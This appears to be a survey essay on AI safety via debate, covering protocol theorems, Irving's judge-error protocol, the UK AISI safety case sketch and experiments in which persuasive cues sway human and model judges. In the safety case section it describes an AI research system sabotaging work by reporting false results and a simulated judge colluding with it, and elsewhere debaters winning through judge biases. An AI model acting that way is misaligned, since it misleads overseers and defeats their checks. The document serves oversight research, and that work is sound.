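$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

however much computing power the estimator has. Soundness puts a limit on what a prover can earn by giving wrong answers. For every prover there is an estimator, needing a limited multiple of the prover's own computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

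$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that is always right therefore earns more than one that is right half the time, provided that $\eta$ is small enough.

### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing

Only completeness requires stability. The false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, which defeated the older protocol, shows why soundness doesn't. The estimator has run the fast test, which shows that the number is composite, so it gives the claim a probability of zero and the prover earns nothing at the start. The prover then splits the range of possible factors in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. The estimator can't tell which half does, so it predicts that exactly one of the two claims is false, with equal probability for each.

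The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations to express this. If it gave each half an independent 0.5 probability of being clear, both would be clear, and the number prime, with probability 0.25, which contradicts its first answer.

The prover now has to pick a half and predict the direction of the estimator's error. It can't locate the factor either, so it can only guess, and its expected gain is zero. The same is true after every further halving. The debate ends at a single number, to which the estimator assigns a probability of $2^{-1024}$ of being a factor. The judge divides and finds that the number isn't a factor. If the prover had predicted that the estimator's probability was too high, it gains $2^{-1024}$, but the tiny risk of losing almost the whole stake exactly offsets this gain. Under the old rules, the same answer from the judge would have won the prover the debate.

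This reasoning applies whether or not the argument was fragile. The estimator only has to give probabilities that this particular prover can't exploit, on average over the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can always find such probabilities without knowing the true answers. Their construction starts with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever a test based on the prover's strategy can tell the estimates from the true answers, the construction adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left.

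Nobody could carry out this construction, because each nudge requires comparing the estimates with the truth. It proves that a suitable estimator exists, so training has to find one by other means. The estimator also depends on the prover it faces, which makes this a Stackelberg game, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to it.

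### What the guarantee costs

With $\rho=4$ and a depth of three, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is $1/4^4$, or $1/256$. The last round alone can add or subtract up to 1, so the advantage of honesty may show only in an average over many debates. Ordinary recursive debate is worse. If a challenger picks one of twelve subclaims at random in each of three rounds, it finds a single hidden flaw once in $12^3=1{,}728$ debates on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their own protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, here 64, for a useful training signal.

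The estimator's computation is the larger problem. The theorem bounds the size of its circuit by a multiple of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split and $n$ the length of the question. Each gate in the circuit may consult the prover's own model. The exponential comes from the table of combinations, which has $2^q$ entries. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 for two subclaims, 1.6 million for six and about 825 billion for twelve, so splitting the drug question into its twelve studies is already impractical.

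The margin $\eta$ adds to this because it must be much smaller than $1/256$. To guarantee correct answers on more than 95 per cent of questions at this depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it to $1/25{,}600$, which makes $1/\eta^2$ about 655 million. With six subclaims, these two factors alone multiply to about $10^{15}$. The guarantee also assumes that the prover lacks answers to its subclaims on at most one question in 25,600, and that its splits are unstable on at most one in 25,600. These are upper bounds from a proof, and an estimator that has learned to make sensible guesses may need far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question is how to use the protocol's ideas in training real language models.

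Greater stability also requires more computation, because conclusions become stable by resting on many pieces of evidence, and each additional piece multiplies the estimator's bound by more than eight. Six studies, four of which favour the drug, have the same $\rho$ of 4 as twelve studies, eight of which favour it, because overturning one of the four removes the majority. With six studies, however, the debate saves little, because three rounds of six-way splits produce only 216 final questions, compared with the 64 debates.

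Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover can make a fragile argument stable by offering several pieces of evidence for each claim and combining them by vote. This is safe only if the pieces are independent enough, which the protocol doesn't check. Twelve studies that all use the same faulty dataset would look like robust support. The developer has to rule out such shared errors in some other way.

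Prover-estimator debate can't reliably reward a true claim when the prover knows no stable argument for it. To avoid this problem in mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose asking for proofs in Lean and keeping the protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain observations.

### Objecting to the split itself

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, found a simpler way to use the same condition. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim and the debate continues there, until the judge decides the last one.

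Suppose the proposer falsely claims that eight of the twelve studies support the drug. At most six really do, so at least two of the eight are misdescribed. A challenger who picks one of the eight at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one, without having to find the flaw or use a table of probabilities. In general, solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, gives both the best way to pick and $\rho$. Complexity theorists call $\rho$ fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it is the same as stability. The challenger picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$ in each round, so the probability of doing so in all $d$ rounds is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that lower bound is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim with 95 per cent probability.

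The limit on sensitivity also rules out the false proof that RSA-2048 is prime. If each split may have a $\rho$ of at most 4, a claim that depends on all of its parts being true can have at most four parts. Three rounds therefore produce at most 64 final questions, and a 64th of the possible factors is far more than any judge could check.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question rather than on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the challenger doesn't need to tailor its strategy to its opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The honest proposer must still know the right answers to its own subclaims.

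They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. If the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity $\rho$ in each of $d$ rounds, such a protocol needs a number of queries proportional to $\rho^d$ to find a flaw. For a claim that depends on 50 papers out of 99 at each of three levels, this is on the order of 125,000 queries. The exclusion of fragile arguments is therefore not specific to these two designs, and a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge to avoid it.

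### Overruling the judge on a few questions

Both protocols treat the judge's final answer as the truth, and prover-estimator debate also gives it the highest stake. Stability limits the damage from a mistaken judge. If the judge wrongly rejects one of the eight favourable studies, the rest are still a majority. But neither protocol checks how often the judge is wrong, or whether a debater can choose questions that the judge will get wrong.

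Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. He leaves errors in known places to other remedies. His protocol lets the challenger mark a set of questions in advance. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, the challenger may replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes. If $R(x)=1$ means that question $x$ is marked, the set has to satisfy

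$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution that specifies how often each question comes up.

When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win in equilibrium exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any $\varepsilon$ fraction of the questions. If its argument depends on a small enough set of answers, the challenger marks and overturns those answers. The judge's real mistakes form one such set if, as assumed, the judge errs on at most an $\varepsilon$ fraction of the questions. A challenger who knows where the mistakes are can mark them and put in the correct answers, so a false claim can't win by exploiting them.

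In the ledger, the judge misreads only entry 813. If $\mu$ gives all entries equal weight and $\varepsilon$ is just over $1/1{,}024$, the challenger may mark one entry. It marks number 813 and replaces the judge's 67 with 61, and the false total loses. But a challenger can also defeat the true total by changing any one entry. No sum of single readings is robust to one error, so neither debater can win as proposer. The proposer would need redundant evidence, such as three copies of the ledger and a majority vote on each entry. This helps only if the judge reads at least two of the three copies correctly. If the same bookkeeper wrote them all, the judge misreads every copy of entry 813, and the challenger has to change two of those readings to correct the majority, but a challenger allowed two changes can also overturn any true total.

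### Which questions to count

The judge's error rate depends on $\mu$, the distribution of questions it is measured on. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters actually bring before the judge. The two can differ greatly. If a proposer has learned that the judge has trouble with handwriting, it steers every debate to entry 813, so the judge is wrong in every debate even though it is wrong about only one entry in 1,024. Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions isn't enough to make a debate safe.

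Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters. But if they use it for $\mu$ in this example, entry 813 makes up all of the questions, and marking it would exceed any small allowance. The challenger then can't mark the entry, even though the rule is meant for this very case. The natural distribution would let the challenger mark it, but developers may not know what that distribution is. With either choice, developers must still assume that people are right on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions.

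A broad natural distribution also lets the challenger mark too many answers. The twelve questions about this drug are a tiny fraction of all the questions that people ordinarily answer, so the challenger could mark all twelve, and the majority argument would lose even though it is stable. If $\mu$ contains only the twelve studies, with equal weight, and $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent, the challenger may mark only one of them and the argument survives. Irving's rule measures errors against whatever population of questions the developer chose, rather than against the parts of the argument, as stability does.

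Marking the questions is also difficult in practice, because the marked set may be far too large to write down and the challenger mustn't be able to change it during the debate. Irving solves this by saving a snapshot of the challenger, Bob, after the question has come up but before the debate starts. This snapshot, named Cliff, is queried to find out whether a question is marked. It returns to its saved state after each query, so its answers can't depend on earlier queries. Both debaters continue from a point after the snapshot, so they can predict what Cliff will do. The protocol checks the allowance by drawing questions from $\mu$ and counting how many Cliff rejects. If Cliff rejected none of 3,000, for example, we could be about 95 per cent confident that it rejects fewer than one in a thousand.

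Cliff must think through a great deal in advance, perhaps more than any model could. Irving considers building up the set gradually as the debate goes down the tree, but the judge may face the same question in different branches, so the protocol can't simply divide the allowance among them. He is also unsure how much of the equilibrium survives when the debaters have limited computing power. The challenger could then mark only sets that it can describe efficiently, and Irving has only an intuition that some useful guarantee would remain.

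Irving had asked for assumptions about people that experiments could verify. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai said he didn't see how an experiment could establish $\varepsilon$, because many of the questions we would put to the judge have no known correct answers. Irving replied that spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which give some information about $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on the task they need it for, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would set $\varepsilon$ to the level of error that useful arguments can withstand, which may be lower than the judge's actual error rate. If people are wrong about 2 per cent of the questions and useful work stops when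 $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5 per cent, the protocol protects against only part of their mistakes.

Dai's other objection was that very few arguments may be this robust. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and $\mu$ is uniform over all programs. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so the challenger can mark all of them. The proposer can then win only in cases that it could have proved without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether the challenger really chooses its set after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, the challenger does. Irving's replies concern only the choice of $\varepsilon$ and don't answer this objection. A narrower $\mu$ would weaken the objection, as with the twelve studies, but someone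 then has to decide which questions belong to the topic and know the judge's error rate on them.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude a model of people. Tiredness mostly causes random mistakes, but manipulation causes mistakes in a direction the manipulator can predict. This predictability makes a judge-specific cue useful to a debater.

### Where a safety case relies on the judge

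The debate safety case sketch from the UK AI Security Institute shows how heavily a company relying on debate would depend on the judge. UK AISI imagines an AI system that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol, and has to argue that the system is safe to use. The argument has four main claims: the system has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being right most of the time, this remains true after deployment, and the occasional remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

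The claim that playing well means being right depends on the judge's reliability. Since nobody can check the system's answers directly, UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and puts every final question to a judge. The company has to show that debate produces nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process's answers are true. A proof about the protocol could support the first point, but no theorem about debate can establish the second, because it depends on the judge.

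The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgement, so the company has to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model doesn't add too many of its own. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so it worries only about systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions. Its main concern about the simulated judge is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, possibly in collusion with the system being trained.

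The sketch makes a separate claim of stability, meaning that small changes in the input probabilities wouldn't change the outcome. It gives no evidence for this claim because UK AISI doesn't yet know how to support it. UK AISI considers the gap more a problem for usefulness than for safety, since a protocol can decline to answer when an argument is unstable. With systematic error in the judge, by contrast, the system would learn to give wrong answers with confidence. The sketch requires several debates about a finished research paper to all end in the paper's favour before anyone uses it. This helps against chance errors, but a judge biased towards the paper would favour it in every debate.

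The sketch tries to make the judge's task easier by excluding questions about values and keeping to AI research, where moral and emotional biases probably matter less. Faulty reasoning would still be a problem. UK AISI suggests giving judges better tools, carefully choosing the number and type of judges, and letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. It expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

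UK AISI proposes testing human judges with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. Judges who do well there may do worse on questions that nobody can verify. On those questions, researchers can only look for biases they already know about, and the sketch leaves open how small a systematic error would have to be.

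## Experiments with human judges

Since at least 2022, researchers have been running trial debates of the kind UK AISI suggests. People who don't know the answer to a question read a debate about it, or take part in one, and then choose between two answers. Most of these experiments measure whether debate makes judges more accurate. Testing whether it also makes them harder to sway with a cue requires a different design.

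### Stories the judge can't read

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a long story or article that the judge couldn't. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried one-turn and then two-turn debates, and neither made judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* allowed longer exchanges, with people as debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after a consultancy in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

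That team also sorted the judges' mistakes by cause. In consultancies, 52 per cent of the mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates, 46 per cent came from errors by the honest debater. More skilled consultants should cause more mistakes by obscuring evidence, while more skilled honest debaters should make fewer errors, so the team expected the advantage of debate to grow as debaters improve.

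In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. People answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after reading debates, compared with 60 per cent without help.

Debaters in both experiments could quote the hidden text. Khan and colleagues had a program compare each quotation with the story and mark it as verified if the words matched exactly, so the judge could rely on the quoted text without trusting the debater. Suppose the question is whether a captain left his ship out of fear or under orders, and one debater quotes a line in which he reads the order. The mark shows that the line is in the story, but not that it answers the question. The other debater can quote a verified line about the captain's shaking hands, and the judge then has to weigh the two.

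These gains may have little to do with argument. A judge who can't see the story starts near chance, and two debaters looking for the best lines on each side will show him most of the relevant text. A good search tool might do nearly as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief he already holds. Giving some judges the same verified quotations without the arguments could separate the effect of the information from the effect of the argument.

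Hiding the story also gives the judge an unusual handicap. A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning, and quotations don't help much with that.

### The same cue on either side

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) builds the swap test into debates about four detective stories. Language models wrote both sides, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gives three speeches, first recounting the facts that favour it, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other side's. The judge reads the debate but not the story.

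In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. One side correctly accuses Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet, and mentions heel marks in the bedroom. The other side accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

Liu and colleagues first produced a plain debate for each story. They then rewrote the later speeches of one side so that they contained one of four cues, and left the other side's speeches as they were. They did this for the side accusing the culprit and for the side accusing the innocent suspect, with two versions each time. The total is

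$$4\times(1+4\times2\times2)=68$$

debates. After exclusions, 369 people recruited online had each judged one debate. Of these, 297 read a debate with a cue and 72 read a plain one. Everyone earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

To analyse the verdicts, Liu and colleagues call the side that speaks first A and the other B, and fit

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y_i=1)=\alpha+\beta X_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if judge $i$ chose side A, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The predictor $X_i$ is $+1$ if the cue is on side A, $-1$ if it is on side B and 0 if there is no cue. If judges ignored the cues, they would choose A equally often wherever the cue was, and $\beta$ would be zero. This is the swap test applied across many judges, since nobody judges the same debate twice. The equation doesn't include which side is right. An easy story or a persuasive suspect can't produce the effect, because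 every story appears with the cue on each side.

Judges chose side A 66.9 per cent of the time when it had the cue and 49.7 per cent of the time when side B had it. Moving the cue from B to A therefore raised A's share by about 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report half of this, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side with the cue (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

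The equation fits the plain debates less well. In those debates, 70.8 per cent of judges chose side A, more than when A had the cue. The equation assumes that a cue pushes equally hard in either direction from a common starting point, estimated at 61 per cent. With only 72 judges, the discrepancy may be chance. The evidence for the shift comes mainly from comparing the two groups that read a cue, which doesn't involve the plain debates.

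No single cue had a statistically significant effect. Each had only 72 to 76 judges, and every interval includes zero:

| Cue | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards it (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one fact from the opening as the standard for everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relies on one of seven fallacies, such as a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
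| Jargon | Describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argues at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The estimates are too close together for the experiment to rank the cues. Verbosity has the largest estimate, but the longer speech also contains an additional reason with its own facts, and a judge who gives that reason some weight isn't making a mistake. The other three rewrites add no new evidence, and their estimates of 7 to 9 points are similar to the pooled figure.

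According to the published counts, the side with the cue won 58.6 per cent of the 297 debates that had one, while the side accusing the real culprit won 51.5 per cent of them. A policy rewarded for winning before these judges would therefore have gained more by adopting a cue than by being right. But four stories are a small sample, and the experimenters had picked innocent suspects whom many earlier readers thought guilty. The truth would presumably count for more in stories with weaker false suspects. The confidence interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the choice of stories, since it comes from resampling only the judges.

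### What the judges noticed

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker and say that their design balances the speaking order. But the design balances it only across the four stories, with the culprit's accuser always speaking first in two and always second in the other two. The gap could equally mean that the stories in which the accuser spoke first were easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72 per cent in the story about a missing quarterback to 29 per cent in the one about a missing briefcase. To measure the effect of speaking order, an experimenter would have to run the same debate in both orders.

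After the verdict, judges were asked whether they had noticed biased arguing. About 55 per cent of those who read a cue said yes, as did 49 per cent of those who read a plain debate. Only 88 of the 297, or 30 per cent, named the side with the cue, and 11 per cent named the kind of cue. Judges who named the side with the cue had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Noticing a cue may help people resist it, but because the question came after the verdict, people who had rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased. Judges who named the side with the cue were about as accurate as the rest, with 52 per cent correct compared with 51.

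Judges familiar with the cue followed it as often as those who weren't, and people who knew detective stories well were right less often than people who didn't (42 against 58 per cent).

Judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77 per cent), compared with 86 of 186 (46 per cent) for the others. Nearly all of this difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who cited something else. In the quarterback story, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help when the decisive clue is physical, but they don't know in advance whether it is. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the cues, since those who cited it chose the side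 with the cue in 31 of 45 debates.

### Cues made to order

The size of the shift depends on how Liu and colleagues made the cues. They had six language models judge each debate before any person saw it. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side with the cue and none changed away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from cues that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect.

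Like the screening, training on a judge's verdicts selects whatever worked, but over far more attempts, so the screening is a crude and mild version of the selection a policy would undergo in training. The screening also allows a test of transfer from models to people. Cues chosen for their effect on models swayed people too, which is some evidence that models and people share a bias. A stronger test would include rewritten debates that failed the screening, to see whether they swayed people less.

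The models that wrote the debates were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn these cues by themselves. Every judge read a debate, and no comparison group read a single accusation or only the facts of the case, so we can't say whether an opponent weakens a cue. With a lone advocate, the shift might have been 20 points or the same 8.6.

### Trusting the model's answer

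*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies what people do when the model has no opponent. It starts from an influential result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), which found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Cross-examining the model seemed to help people tell its good answers from its bad ones.

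Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse results on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who got the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model at all. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the model when you don't.

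That strategy can beat both partners without anyone evaluating anything. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of a set of questions with four options, and guesses the rest. She gets 47.5 per cent right. The model gets 70 per cent right, whether or not she knows the answer. If she copies it whenever she doesn't know, the pair scores

$$0.3+0.7\times0.7=0.79$$

The judge has caught errors only on questions she could have answered herself, and oversight matters most on the questions she couldn't answer.

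The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. On QuALITY, where people had five minutes and couldn't read the whole story, conversation length made no difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have helped little there, since hardly anyone could already know the answers.

They then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for each option, which amounts to a debate with one turn. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time, which was significantly worse, and those who also read the arguments were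 right 73 per cent of the time, which was no better than the model alone.

The main experiment gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer by GPT-4 and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave final estimates. Everyone knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

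The research questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so anyone who had copied its answers would have matched or beaten both groups. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

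People's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong. It rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But several participants wrote that they had become surer of the model's answer because they had found nothing against it.

Some of that gain in confidence is reasonable. If twenty minutes of research would expose a third of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one, then finding nothing should raise confidence from 75 per cent to about 82. But confidence in the exposed answers should fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75 per cent to about 55. Someone who correctly judges the strength of what they find will, on average, lose confidence in false claims. These participants gained confidence in them, so they were overestimating what their research could rule out, or reading ambiguous findings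 in the model's favour.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because all the participants saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. Comparing them with a group that did its research first would show how much seeing the answer influenced them. GPT-4 may also have been wrong on the very questions where online material is misleading.

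The experiment matters for debate mainly because its baseline is open consultancy. In the hidden-story experiments, a judge who always believed the consultant scored 50 per cent. A real system may be right far more often, in which case a judge who always believes it will score well but provide no oversight. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. They tested simple protocols and didn't try debates with several turns.

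### Changing a mistaken belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a test of longer debates with no hidden text. People made 507 judgements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements, which they would see debated, and said how confident they were. The experimenters kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal.

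Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two narrower statements, with three short turns each. In one debate, the honest side said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and mentioned that Concorde had entered service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judges couldn't look anything up, so a judge who remembered seeing Concorde could check the reply from memory, but any other judge had to decide which side sounded better informed.

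Among the 92 people who judged the statement they had just seen debated, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Another 80 people instead questioned a single consultant, an advocate with no opponent. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger increase than among those who read a debate.

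The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, and groups that start low by chance tend to improve. The final scores differ by 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of 80 and 92 people. When a third group of 89 read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4 per cent were right. This is almost the same score, but it isn't significantly better than guessing.

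The benefit went mostly to people whose general belief was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, while accuracy among people whose general belief was right rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither rise was significant by itself, and the first group had much more room to improve.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier found the opposite pattern on subjects where people hold stronger views. Their judges had either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 or climate change, and assessed factual claims with two opposed AI advisers (debate) or a single one (consultancy). Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. On COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2 points, and sceptics by only 4.7.

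The strength of the judges' beliefs may explain the difference. People who have barely thought about exascale computers have little to defend, while many have argued about COVID-19 for years. If so, debate corrects a casual mistake more easily than a settled one, and on contested subjects the verdict still depends partly on what the judge already believed. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their questions, debaters and procedures.

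Language models also judged the same debates about science and technology. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 per cent of the time before the debates and 79 per cent afterwards, a fall that may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48. The contrast in the paper's title partly reflects different starting points, since the larger models already knew most of the answers and the people didn't. To reduce this difference, the experimenters instructed models to adopt right or wrong general beliefs, which lowered their accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then produced significant gains in two of the five larger models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4. However, the experimenters had also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so some of them may have been role-playing.

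### Winning by being right and winning by cue

Debate seems to make people more accurate on average. The gains are large when the debaters can show evidence that the judge lacks, and smaller and less certain when they can't. Even so, judges may still respond to cues. If honest and dishonest debaters use a cue equally often, its effects on accuracy cancel out, and an experiment that measures only accuracy won't detect its influence. In the detective debates, cues influenced the judges' verdicts, but judges were right just over half the time with or without them.

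Training is more sensitive to this, because it rewards each debater for winning. In the debates about science and technology, the true statement won 57.6 per cent of the time, so defending it gave a debater an advantage of 15 points over its opponent. In the detective debates, having the cue gave an advantage of 17 points. The comparison is rough, because the questions and judges were different and the cues had passed a screening, but it suggests that the reward for a good cue can be about as large as the reward for being right. An experiment that moved the same cue between sides in both debates and consultancies would show whether having an opponent reduces the reward for a good cue.

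A judge's confidence doesn't reliably show whether a debater proved the point or merely persuaded the judge. In the debates about science and technology, 61 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the side with the cue. Training only on confident verdicts would have improved the signal from the science and technology debates but probably damaged the signal from the detective debates.

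Adding judges has a similar problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. Majority votes were right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards, the largest gain for people in any of its experiments. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing further. But voting also strengthens any bias the judges share. If three judges each independently choose the true side with probability 0.576, their majority chooses it 61 per cent of the time. If they each choose the side with the cue with probability 0.586, their majority chooses that side 63 per cent of the time.

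## Experiments with language-model judges

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, so researchers can have the same model judge thousands of debates. A model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, which gives researchers some idea of how it evaluated an argument. Suppose a critic says that a program fails on an empty list. The judge may verify the claim by tracing the program on an empty list, or it may treat the claim as testimony and only consider how believable the critic sounds. Either method can lead to the right verdict, so researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which one the judge used.

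### Following the speaker

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested four model judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, on nine sets of questions with one right and one wrong answer each. Gemini 1.5 Pro also argued for the answers. When the experimenters assigned the sides, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but consultancy with assigned sides is an easy baseline to beat.

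Judges who answered without help were a harder baseline for debate to beat. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the article worked better. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics, logic and science, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and any gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone.

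The same experiment compared consultancy with debate when the arguing model defends the answer it would have given anyway. In consultancy, judges mostly accepted that answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, with an opponent arguing against it, they rejected wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, the two effects roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy was about the same in both setups.

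Two judges can be equally accurate but differ in how useful they are for training. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer is right 70 times and rewards all 30 mistakes. A judge that rejects 15 of the mistakes and 15 of the correct answers is also right 70 times, but rewards only 15 mistakes. The first judge gives every answer the same reward, so the model can't learn anything about correctness from it.

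Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The experimenters suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. If so, checking an argument helps a judge only when it can check competently, and a weak judge may do better by trusting a strong speaker. The experimenters also had debaters write four drafts of each speech and submit the most persuasive. This seemed to help them win, but it didn't make the verdicts significantly more accurate.

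### A critic who may agree

In that experiment, one debater always had to oppose the other, even when the other was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes this requirement. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes its own answer to a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family labels the answer right or wrong. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which uses the same answer but no critic.

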